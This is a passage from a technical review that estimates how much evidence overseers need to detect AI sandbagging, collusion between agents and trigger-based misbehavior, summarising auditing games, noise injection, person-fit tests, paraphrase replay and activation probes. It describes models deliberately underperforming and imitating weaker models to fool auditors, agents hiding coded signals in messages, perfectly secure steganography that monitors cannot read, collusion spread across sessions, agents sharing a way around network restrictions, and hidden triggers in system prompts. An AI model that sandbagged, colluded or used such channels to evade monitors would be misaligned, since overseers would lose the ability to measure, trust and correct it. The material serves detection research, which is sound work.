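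The benchmark might also have happened to put tempting wrong answers at E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options in 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after. With the rotated options, its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

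The preference was less consistent for individual questions. Llama chose the same letter before and after the rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it tracked position. The evidence also comes from one model explicitly told to underperform. Cacioli warns that other pressures might cause the same shift in honest models, and that a more capable model could choose wrong answers by their content and show no preference for any position.

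### The same model under two conditions

A sandbagging model usually scores above chance, so the overseer needs an estimate of what it would score if it tried. The overseer can get this estimate by testing the model in a setting where it has no reason to hide its ability. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% takes about 1,080 questions in each setting, at a one-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power. Detecting a fall to 60% takes about 280, and a fall to 50% about 70.

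These figures assume different questions in each condition. If the model answers the same questions twice, their difficulty cancels out, and only the answers that change between right and wrong matter. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only in the normal condition, and c the share that it gets right only in the suspect one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired answers, checks whether b exceeds c by more than chance would explain. The number of questions it needs is about

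n = [1.645√(b + c) + 0.842√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If b is 7.5% and c is 2.5%, 10% of the answers change, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points, and the test needs about 245 questions. If 20% of the answers change, detecting the same fall takes about 490 questions. If the answers in the two conditions were unrelated, about 44% would change, and the paired test would need as many questions as the unpaired one.

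Even a large paired test can miss a small drop in accuracy. In Cacioli's second experiment, the instruction to underperform lowered Qwen's accuracy on the 2,000 questions by 1.25 percentage points, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.07). That p-value implies that about 9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Detecting a drop this small with 80% power would take about 3,600 questions.

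A significant fall in accuracy still doesn't prove sandbagging, because any change in the prompt might affect accuracy. A control prompt helps separate the two explanations. In the first experiment, Cacioli also told the models that they were taking a high-stakes test and that someone would closely check their answers for errors. This prompt was similar in tone to the sandbagging prompt but didn't ask for mistakes, and accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the honest scores.

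The choice of questions can also create a false difference. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave models a harmless test but, in one condition, described it as a proxy for a test of dangerous capabilities. That condition included only questions that the same model had answered correctly in the plain condition. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right on any attempt. Its accuracy on the selected questions is 100% in the first run because of how they were selected, but would be about 80% in a repeat under identical conditions. An overseer who selects questions this way should repeat the plain condition on them and use the second score as the baseline.

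### Adding noise to the model

An overseer with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can change the model instead of the prompt. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights. They expected noise to make honest models perform worse, but thought it might disrupt sandbagging before it destroyed the ability the model was hiding.

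Each test used five random patterns of noise at about 100 strengths. The improvement ratio, which is the highest accuracy with noise divided by the accuracy without it, was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for sandbagging ones. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right about 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

In one setting, Mistral Large was not told to underperform but came across a note saying that a high score would prevent its deployment. Without added noise, it solved two-thirds of 30 math problems, while two versions with added noise solved all 30.

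The method needs few questions, but the model must answer each one under every combination of noise pattern and strength. With 500 combinations, a 100-question test requires 50,000 answers. Luck also inflates the highest of the 500 scores. If an honest model had a true accuracy of 50% on 100 questions and the 500 scores were independent, the highest would typically be about 65%, for a ratio of 1.3. Scores at similar noise levels are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the overseer still has to compare the ratio with those of honest models on a test of the same length.

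### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

If an overseer can't change the model and doesn't know how well it scores when it tries, the pattern of the model's answers may still provide evidence of sandbagging. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones is suspicious even if its total score is normal.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this comparison precise. It gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of passing the item is

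P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of many models. They can then calculate the probability of a new model's full set of answers, given its estimated ability. To get the person-fit statistic, l_z, they take the logarithm of that probability, subtract the logarithm's expected value, and divide by its standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of answers is unusual for a model of that ability.

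For example, a model's ability might give it a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. If it passes nine easy items and one hard one, l_z is 0. If it passes six easy items and four hard ones, its total is still ten, but l_z is about −4.5.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models were therefore hiding their willingness to comply with harmful requests rather than an ability. The researchers set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction.

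| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| On its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Caution on every item is hard to detect because the answers look like those of an ordinary but more cautious model. Comparing each model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of those runs, but this method requires an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally.

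More items might not help much. With the simplest of three versions of the prompt, the person-fit test flagged 11 of 11 runs that had caution in one category when it used 100 items, and 10 of 11 when it used all 196. Among runs that had caution on every item, it flagged 1 of 11 with 100 items and 2 of 11 with 196. These rates are imprecise because each combination of prompt and type of caution had only 10 or 11 runs. The 95% interval for a rate of 10 out of 11 is 59% to almost 100%.

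A 10% false alarm rate is also high for judging a model, because most flags will be false if few models sandbag. Lowering the rate to 1% would mean setting the threshold by the one or two most unusual of the 171 honest models. A stricter test therefore needs more honest models for comparison, and adding questions can't make up for having too few.

### A blind test of the methods

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the blind test mentioned earlier, in which auditors had trouble telling which of five models were sandbagging. A red team had prepared the models to defeat the auditors' methods. The auditors could compare the five with one small model they knew to be honest.

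The red team had trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers verify the hidden ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, but two had quirks that the red team hoped would cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the auditors' honest model with extra layers that did nothing.

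The rules required the password to raise a sandbagger's accuracy on some task by at least 10 percentage points, and the gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. A gain of exactly 10 points is significant under the exact version of McNemar's test only if at most 20 of the 100 answers change from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using activation probes. They correctly accused Oak, but they also accused all three benign models and cleared Cedar. If those three models were a fair sample, the false alarm rate would be at least 37%, at 95% confidence. However, the game's scoring rules may have led the auditors to overstate how confident they were.

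The table shows what each method found, including results from after the researchers had revealed which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Evidence of sandbagging | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Some suspicion of Oak, none of Cedar | Odd habits, and ordinary mistakes by a weak model |
| Changing the prompt | An 8-point gain for Oak on hacking challenges | Benign models sometimes gained as much |
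| Deception probes | High scores for Cedar on many tasks | Double negatives, and too narrow a set of normal chats for comparison |
| Training on one example | Large gains for Cedar, and for Oak after the game | Benign models also improved on some tasks |
| Adding noise | Slightly larger gains where models sandbagged | Models also gained where they were not sandbagging |

The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which defeated tests that relied on outputs alone. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, without accusing any benign models.

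Searching through prompts also requires many questions. The auditors tried at least 16 system prompts and had trouble running enough repeats. If an overseer tests 16 prompts and applies the Bonferroni correction, detecting a gain from 65% to 70% takes about 2,240 questions in each condition, instead of the 1,080 needed for one prompt. Detecting a gain wouldn't show whether it came from sandbagging, since unrelated prompts raised the scores of some benign models.

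The probes were the most useful method in the first phase, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also describes probes as varying from model to model and generalizing poorly across kinds of deception.

Adding noise worked much less well than it had for Tice and colleagues. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they performed well, compared with about 2 for models simply told to underperform. If the ratios were normally distributed with the reported spreads, the AUROC from one task would be about 0.66. Averaging over about 16 independent tasks would give 80% power at a 5% significance level, but a model that sandbags on only one kind of task would not provide that many independent tasks.

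### Gains after training

The auditors did somewhat better when they could train the models. They trained the suspect model repeatedly on one example of a stronger model solving a task, then used the version with the highest score. Cedar improved so much that they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

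The size of a gain can be misleading. Oak's password raised its score on the 78 hacking challenges by only 13 points, so training seems to have done more than reveal what the model was hiding. Benign models also improved. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the auditors still believed it was sandbagging.

So the null hypothesis can't be that an honest model gains nothing. With enough questions, an overseer could measure Baobab's 10-point gain precisely and still wrongly accuse it of sandbagging. The overseer also needs to know how much honest models usually gain. Suppose the overseer flags a model only if it gains more than every honest model in a comparison group. If the suspect is honest and otherwise similar to the group, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. A 5% false alarm rate then requires 19 honest models. With only one, as in the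 auditing game, the rate would be 50%.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize removing sandbagging over detecting it. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous skill can train the model on a correct example and use the higher of the two scores, without working out why the first score was low. In the game, training on one example from the same kind of task restored both sandbaggers' full performance. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score.

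Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may respond to training more easily than a model that hides its abilities in pursuit of its own goals. Such a model might perform well whenever it recognizes training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. The researchers studied only ten models with one team of auditors, so they don't estimate how often any method would work.

### When the sandbagging strategy is known

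These methods need so much data partly because the overseer doesn't know how a sandbagging model would behave. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, studied simulated agents whose strategy is known exactly. Each agent takes up to 50 tests of dangerous ability, with scores from 0 to 90. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it to act freely for a set number of further steps.

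The dangerous agent's objective is to score high both during the tests and after release, so it has to choose how much ability to show. The researchers calculated its best strategy, which gives the probability of every possible score at every step. They compared this agent with an incapable one that always takes the least dangerous action and scores 0 on 95% of tests. Both hypotheses are therefore fully specified, so the overseer can use a likelihood ratio test.

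A few scores can then be enough to distinguish the dangerous agent from the incapable one. The dangerous agent's favorite action scores 90 75% of the time, while the incapable agent scores 90 1% of the time, so a single 90 has a likelihood ratio of 75. When the dangerous agent uses this action, the log likelihood ratio from one test averages about 3.6, more than the 3.0 needed for a ratio of 20.

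The full test works less well when the agent has to hide more of its ability. With a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly. With a limit of 100 points and 100 steps of freedom after release, it was almost useless. An agent can score 90 at most once under that limit, so it has to choose the safest action nearly every time, as the incapable agent does. When both choose the same action, every score has a likelihood ratio of 1.

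Dyer and colleagues treat sandbagging as the null hypothesis, so the significance level in their test is the chance of clearing an agent that sandbags. They suggest making sandbagging easier to detect by keeping agents from knowing how strict the limit is or how long they might be free after release.

For a real model, an overseer would have to guess both of those beliefs, as well as the model's goals and how each action affects its score. A model that knew about the test might also choose a different strategy, which would make the calculated likelihood ratios wrong.

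## How many interactions collusion detection needs

Collusion involves at least two agents, and each may look innocent alone. Suppose a second AI agent reviews the audit-log agent's code, which contains 100 bugs, including ten that hide the audit-log agent's commands. The reviewer misses 20 of the 100, and an honest reviewer might miss just as many. But if the 20 include all ten bugs that hide commands, the two agents may be working together. A reviewer that independently misses each bug with a probability of 20% would miss all ten about once in ten million reviews.

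*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of agents that bid for contracts on behalf of competing suppliers. If the agents secretly agree who will win each round and at what price, each bid can still look reasonable on its own. An overseer has to compare the agents' bids with one another to see the pattern.

### Correlation without contact

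Agents can also act alike without colluding. The ten bugs that hide commands might simply be harder to spot than the other 90. Two sellers' agents might run the same model and so react alike to the same details, or they might read the same market news. Suppose good and bad news are equally common, and each agent raises its price 66% of the time after good news and 34% of the time after bad news. Their choices then have a correlation of about 0.1, even if neither agent has any information about the other.

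If two agents each say yes half the time, a correlation of 0.1 means that they make the same choice in 55% of rounds instead of 50%. At a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power, the number of rounds needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² / r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 785 rounds, and halving the correlation quadruples that number. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so an overseer who doesn't know which pair to suspect has to correct for 45 tests. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26 and the number of rounds to about 1,700. Ten agents could also form 1,013 groups of two or more. Correcting for tests of all these groups would raise the number of rounds to about 2,400 for an effect of the same size.

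This test can't distinguish collusion from shared news, and more rounds only make a correlation caused by news more significant. The overseer can compare rounds that had the same news, since the two sellers' choices should then be unrelated if they aren't colluding. But this removes only the common causes that the overseer has recorded. The overseer can also compare the suspects with a similar pair that can't communicate. If the isolated pair has a correlation of 0.1 and the suspects have one of 0.2, telling them apart takes about 1,500 rounds from each pair.

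### When a whole market is one observation

These numbers apply only if the rounds are independent. In a market, agents respond to earlier prices, so a pattern that starts by chance can last until the market closes. In an extreme case, each agent picks a high or low price at random at the start and never changes it. Two honest agents would then charge the same price in every round of about half the markets and in no round of the others.

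A market of 100 rounds is then a single observation, and detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes 785 markets. With ten markets, the test reaches 80% power only if the agents match in about 92% of them. The same problem arises when agents carry memories between rounds of a session. Most cases are less extreme, and dividing the number of rounds by the design effect gives the number of independent rounds the data are equivalent to.

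An overseer can avoid the problem by shuffling whole markets, pairing one agent's record from one market with the other agent's record from a different market. This shows how often agents agree when they have not interacted. The markets have to be similar, with the same sequence of news if possible, or the shuffling will also remove the innocent correlation that the overseer needs to allow for.

### Thousands of agents on a wiki

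In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models began using a small German wiki as a message board. Over six weeks they posted about 18,000 times, sharing answers to timed research questions and a way around their network restrictions. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tried to measure the coordination from the wiki's public edit logs.

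The test took pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. It then compared this count with the counts after randomly shuffling the agents' names. The first attempt found highly significant coordination (p = 0.0005), but Murtuza had accidentally removed every pair made by a single agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so no shuffle could have produced a higher count, whatever the agents had done.

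In the corrected test, 88.6% of 27,162 pairs came from different agents, a significantly smaller share than expected by chance. The main pattern was single agents editing their own pages several times in a row. But agents did coordinate, since 4,320 revisions, about 32% of the total, contained language they used to relay information, such as requests for a status update.

Popular pages are another common cause of correlation. The corrected test left out eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, that many visiting agents edit whether or not they are coordinating. Including them would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513. The test also had little power. If all 606 agents had made the same number of edits, randomly assigning names would have put different agents in 99.8% of pairs, so coordination could hardly have raised the share. In this case, reading the posts gave much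 better evidence than counting pairs of edits.

### A planned detector for agents from different companies

When agents belong to different companies, an overseer may see only their messages, tool calls and timing. Ghanem's paper, from August 2026, proposes a detector for this situation. It combines five signals:

- how strongly an agent's outputs are related to outcomes, such as who wins, across repeated runs
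- whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the result
- unusual wording
- the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in tool calls

The detector sets its alarm threshold using episodes known to be free of collusion, with a target false alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. A 5% rate required 19 honest models, and by the same reasoning, a 1% rate requires at least 99 of these episodes and a 0.1% rate at least 999.

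The planned experiments have 4, 8 or 16 agents, of which none, a quarter or half collude. An attacker rewrites the colluders' code up to eight times to lower the detector's score, and the detector never trains on the codes used to test it. Ghanem has not yet run these experiments. Every result in the paper is a placeholder, so there is no evidence of how much collusion the detector would catch or how well it would handle new codes.

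Ghanem expects colluders to evade detection by spreading a message over several sessions, because a test that restarts with each session never accumulates enough evidence. An overseer could join the sessions, but only if each agent keeps the same identity across them.

### How much a hidden message gives away

Colluding agents can also hide signals in messages that look ordinary, which is called steganography. For example, two sellers might agree that any remark beginning with S means "hold your price" and any remark beginning with L means "lower it".

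In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of such a scheme by the KL divergence, D, between innocent messages and messages that carry hidden content. Ghanem combines this with the limits on power and total variation distance from the first section to get a ceiling for any monitor with a false alarm rate of f:

recall ≤ f + √(D/2)

If the divergence D is 0.005, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 6% of cases. D covers everything the monitor reads before it decides, so if each message independently contributes 0.005, D is 0.5 for 100 messages and the limit rises to 51%. Catching 80% of cases takes at least 250 messages. If a monitor sees only a quarter of the messages, D falls to a quarter and the maximum gap between the monitor's recall and its false alarm rate halves.

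D can also be exactly zero. A language model uses random numbers to choose among the likely next words. Two agents that share a secret key can encrypt a message so that it looks like random numbers, then use it in place of those numbers. The text has the same probabilities as innocent text, but the partner can use the key to recover the message. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, notes that such perfectly secure schemes exist for language models. A monitor that only reads the messages can't detect these schemes, however many messages it reads.

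Cruder schemes leave traces that accumulate as the text grows. If a sender alters a small share s of a text's n words, the divergence per word is roughly proportional to s², so the total is proportional to ns². To keep the total constant as the text grows, the sender has to reduce s in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of altered words, ns, can grow only in proportion to √n.

This is the square-root law, which *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) credits to Ker and colleagues. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), quadrupling the innocent material only doubles the amount that can be hidden at the same risk of detection. By the same rule, 1,000 altered words in a million are about as easy to detect as 100 in 10,000. Altering 10,000 words in the million instead would make the divergence 100 times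 as large. An overseer who keeps reading will therefore eventually detect a hidden payload that grows faster than √n.

The law has exceptions. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who can write to the cover text can hide a payload proportional to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the different results to disagreement about which schemes are realistic. Language models write their own cover text, so colluding models could use a perfectly secure scheme that the law doesn't cover. Even when the law does apply, colluders may finish before the evidence builds up. In Ghanem's planned experiments, they need to send only one to three bits per round.

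### Testing who reacts to the wording

Denamganaï's test, from October 2026, looks at what the partner does with a message. If the wording contains a code, rewording the message should change the partner's behavior. It should not affect an outsider who doesn't know the code. The overseer can run the test after the event, using logs of the prompts that the partner received:

1. Take a logged prompt that contains a message from the suspected speaker, and have another model reword the message without changing its meaning.
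2. Give the original prompt to the partner's model five times and the reworded one five times. Sort the replies by whether the partner lowers, holds, raises or withdraws its price.
3. Calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of replies.
4. Subtract the distance between two sets of five replies to the original prompt, which measures ordinary randomness.
5. Repeat with an outsider, and subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

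The outsider is a fresh copy of the same model. It has the partner's role and sees the public history, but not the partner's private instructions or notes.

Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers, three buyers and ten hours of trading. All the agents ran DeepSeek v4-flash. The experiment had five conditions, with ten markets and 40 sampled turns in each. In one condition, the speaker used the first-letter code and also stated an intention in plain words. Denamganaï sampled 40 turns in which the coded message and the plain statement agreed and 40 in which they conflicted.

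| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by a monitor reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, stated intention agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
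| Code, stated intention conflicts | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | the same ten markets |

The gap was large whenever there was a code and near zero otherwise. With a code, rewording changed the partner's choices substantially but barely changed the outsider's. Denamganaï calculated the intervals by resampling whole markets and then turns within them, so they allow for similarities between turns in the same market.

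The near-zero gaps would mean little if the outsider ignored every message. The outsider did react to changes in meaning when the speaker stated an intention openly, but the effect was only 0.05, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The replays were fairly reliable, as the partner's most common reply matched its logged action in 92% of turns in the later markets.

The monitors that read only messages did badly. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged none of the 50 markets when it read the speaker's messages alone. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged 35 of the 40 markets with collusion, but also 9 of the 10 without, because honest sellers talked openly about minimum prices. The likelihood ratio of a flag was about 0.97, so a flag was no evidence of collusion. The monitor never named the two colluding agents.

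### Why replaying is more efficient than watching

An overseer who only watches gets one reply per round, under whatever news and prices there were that round. Replaying a round with different wording keeps the rest of the prompt the same, so common causes such as news and prices can't explain differences between the replies. Rewording also changes many features of the text at once, so the overseer doesn't have to guess whether the code uses first letters or punctuation.

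Suppose a remark that begins with L raises from 50% to 60% the chance that the partner lowers its price. This is a correlation of about 0.1, so an overseer who only watches needs about 785 rounds to detect it, even if they know to look at the first letter. Replaying takes a similar total, about 385 replies to each of two wordings, but all of them can come from a few logged turns. Comparing the partner with an outsider raises the total to about 3,100 replies. Replays show only how the partner acts in the situations replayed, so the overseer should still sample several turns.

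The codes in Denamganaï's experiment had much larger effects. Judging from the width of the interval, fewer than ten turns might be enough to detect a gap of 0.59, and each market provided nine suitable turns. But Denamganaï reported results for whole conditions, so the test's false alarm rate for a single market is unknown.

Replaying also has blind spots:

- **Codes in the choice of subject.** If mentioning the weather means "lower your price", a reworded remark about the weather still carries the signal.
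- **Collusion without messages.** Agents with a joint reward may cooperate without a code, and the gap in that condition was near zero.
- **Shared conventions.** If every copy of a model understands the code, the outsider will react too, and the gap will shrink.
- **Earlier messages.** The test rewords only the latest message, so a code in an earlier one remains.
- **Colluders who expect the test.** They could authenticate their messages and so recognize a reworded one.

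A gap shows that two agents have a private channel, but they might use it for harmless shorthand. The experiment also tested an easy case, in which a script wrote the speaker's messages and the partner had explicit instructions to follow the code. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would invent such codes themselves.

### Probing a group of agents

An overseer with access to the models' internals can look for collusion there. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes on committees of four agents. In some runs, two of the agents had secret instructions to steer the vote. The researchers kept 36 runs with collusion and 50 without. A probe scored each agent, and the researchers combined the scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or comparing the top two with the bottom two. No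 way of combining them was best on every task.

They then tested the probes on new kinds of collusion without retraining them. One set had 72 runs of tasks such as code review and stock analysis, and the other had 40 blackjack sessions. In half of these sessions, one player counted cards and signaled the count to another through casual conversation, using a new code each time. The best method for each of four open models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack, but only 0.72 to 0.93 on the other tasks.

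At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of collusion on the other tasks, and one method caught all of it on blackjack. But there were only 36 innocent runs on the other tasks and 20 on blackjack, which is too few to measure a 1% rate. A 1% threshold here means only that no innocent run set off the alarm. At 95% confidence, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8% on the other tasks and 14% on blackjack.

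Monitors that read the blackjack conversations did much worse unless they knew what to look for:

| Monitor | Collusion caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no hint | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hint | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given committee examples | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
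| Claude Sonnet 5, given card-counting examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The committee examples are the fairest comparison because the probes were trained on the same kind of data. The result in the last row was perfect even though the codes in the examples differed from those in the test, which shows that this collusion left signs in the text.

Larger groups can make collusion harder to find. With Qwen3-32B on the tasks other than blackjack, the AUROC of the highest score fell from 0.84 when two of four agents colluded to 0.51 when two of eight did. Adding innocent agents creates more chances for a high score without adding any signal.

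The probes also did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a task in which pairs of agents had to approve each other's work, but a bug prevented them from seeing enough of it to check. The researchers classified at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent wrote about colluding in only two of those. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than chance. The 480 rounds came from 48 runs, so they are not independent. The researchers are unsure whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgment.

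Collusion that arises without instructions can also be too rare to study. In another experiment, Rose and colleagues ran groups of four agents 1,152 times to see whether they would share a solution on a message board, and only four agents did. The researchers suggest using betting tests like those described earlier to accumulate evidence over several interactions, but they have not yet tested this on a large scale.

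*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (November 2026) describes a detector that needs no labeled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that colluding agents share in their internal activations, and it works only when the agents run the same model. On the committee task, its AUROC exceeded 0.5 by 85% as much as the probes' AUROC did, so if the probes scored 1.00, it would score about 0.93. It matched the probes on blackjack.

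## Where more transcripts do not help

Agents that share a secret key can hide messages so well that no amount of reading will reveal them. To detect these messages, an overseer needs a different kind of evidence. More transcripts or a better monitor will help with other problems in earlier sections. For example, an overseer can detect sabotage in 1 episode in 1,000 with about 80,000 transcripts and a monitor that has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

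### The most that n transcripts can show

A test's advantage is the chance that it accuses a misbehaving model minus the chance that it accuses an innocent one. A test with 80% power at a 5% significance level has an advantage of 75 percentage points. With one transcript, the advantage can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two models' transcripts. With n independent transcripts, it can't exceed n times that distance:

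advantage ≤ n × TV

We can prove this by swapping n transcripts from the innocent model, one at a time, for transcripts from the misbehaving model. Each swap changes only one transcript, so it raises the chance of an accusation by at most TV. After n swaps, every transcript comes from the misbehaving model, and the chance has risen by at most n × TV.

Suppose a model sabotages 1 episode in 1,000 and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest one. TV is then at most 0.001, so an advantage of 75 points takes at least 750 transcripts, however good the monitor is. A perfect monitor would need about 1,600. The rest of the 80,000 transcripts are needed because the monitor is imperfect.

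### Why equally small differences can have very different costs

Two tests with the same TV can need very different numbers of transcripts. The squared Hellinger distance, H², predicts the number much better. It adds up, over all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities:

H² = Σ (√p − √q)²

The quantity 1 − H²/2 measures how much the two distributions overlap. For n independent transcripts the overlap is (1 − H²/2)^n, which becomes small once n is a few times 1/H². A reliable test therefore takes 1/H² transcripts, up to a constant factor.

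*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* gives the standard inequalities TV² ≤ H² ≤ 2TV. The number of transcripts needed is therefore on the order of 1/TV at best and 1/TV² at worst. TV is 0.01 in every row of this table.

| Signal | 1/H² | Transcripts for 80% power at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| In 1% of guilty transcripts and no innocent ones | 100 | 160 |
| In 2% of guilty transcripts and 1% of innocent ones | 570 | 790 |
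| In 51% of guilty transcripts and 50% of innocent ones | 10,000 | 15,500 |

Detection takes the fewest transcripts when the misbehavior is something an honest model never does, such as sending its own weights to an unknown server. It takes the most when the only sign is a small change in something honest models do all the time, such as writing bugs. This matches the earlier results for pooled flags, where halving the misbehavior rate ε doubled the number of transcripts needed if there were no false alarms and quadrupled it if there were many.

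For the signals that take the fewest transcripts to detect, the number needed also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand. Pensia and colleagues show this with two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with probability ε. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 misbehaves, and the overseer accepts one wrong verdict per 10,000 models. The test can then miss a tenth of the misbehaving models, so it needs about 2.3/ε transcripts per model. If 999 models in 1,000 misbehave, the same error rate requires about 9.2/ε, because only a long clean record can distinguish the one well-behaved model from the rest.

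When a test requires many transcripts, an overseer should look for behavior that an honest model would never show, or change the task to make misbehavior more common.

### Misbehavior that the tests never trigger

If the total variation distance (TV) is zero, the advantage is zero for any number of transcripts. TV is zero when a model misbehaves only on inputs that the tests don't include, or when it hides its ability by perfectly imitating a weaker model.

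*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the n × TV bound for tampering with deployed AI systems. Such a system combines a model with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, a document search and other software. The researchers made six changes, each to one component, and compared each altered system with the original on 120 tasks. Repeating this for three pairs of models, with three random seeds each, gave 7,560 scored examples.

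In a further experiment, researchers added a harmful instruction to the system prompt that applied only when the user's input contained a trigger. On ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5-7B always made the same decisions with the instruction as without it, and its harm rate was 13.3% in both cases. On 58 inputs with the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful when the instruction was present. For two other models, the figures were 48% and 100%.

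These results come close to, but do not reach, the case where the theorem rules out detection. By the rule of three, even identical decisions on 120 tasks would be consistent with up to 2.5% of ordinary decisions differing. Across the three models, up to 3.4% differed, so a large enough set of ordinary tasks might have exposed some of the tampering.

Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that a model picks up from narrow training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can leave this misbehavior hidden until a trigger appears in the context.

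Detecting misbehavior that depends on a trigger can take many transcripts or be impossible, depending on how often the tests include the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyzes models whose outputs differ only when a trigger is present. If the trigger is in 1 of every 1,000 test inputs, 3,000 inputs have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A trigger made of eight random letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, so random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

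Testing on a wider range of inputs is the best response when the overseer can guess what might trigger the misbehavior. Su and colleagues' results support this. The standard scorer accepted 62% of outputs from a system that altered the model's text after the model wrote it, but it accepted none of the system's outputs on tasks that tested how it handled secrets. For a coding agent, a wider range might include long sessions, security work and tasks that seem unsupervised.

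### Why a better judge can't fill the gap

A more capable judge can notice what a weaker one missed only if the transcripts contain evidence of it. By the data processing inequality, processing data can't add information about where the data came from.

If honest and sabotaging models produce every transcript with the same probability, any judge that reads only the transcript will give each verdict with the same probability for both. More generally, the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of verdicts is at most the TV between the distributions of transcripts. A better judge can use more of the evidence in a transcript but can't add to it.

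Su and colleagues found that stronger judges accepted more of the altered systems' outputs, with a rule-based scorer accepting 88.6% and GPT-5-nano accepting 94.1%. GPT-5-nano's rejections may still have been more informative, because it rejected only 0.3% of the original systems' outputs, while the scorer rejected 2.4%. A rejection therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 from GPT-5-nano and about 5 from the scorer, though the estimate for GPT-5-nano is imprecise because it rejected only about three of the original systems' outputs.

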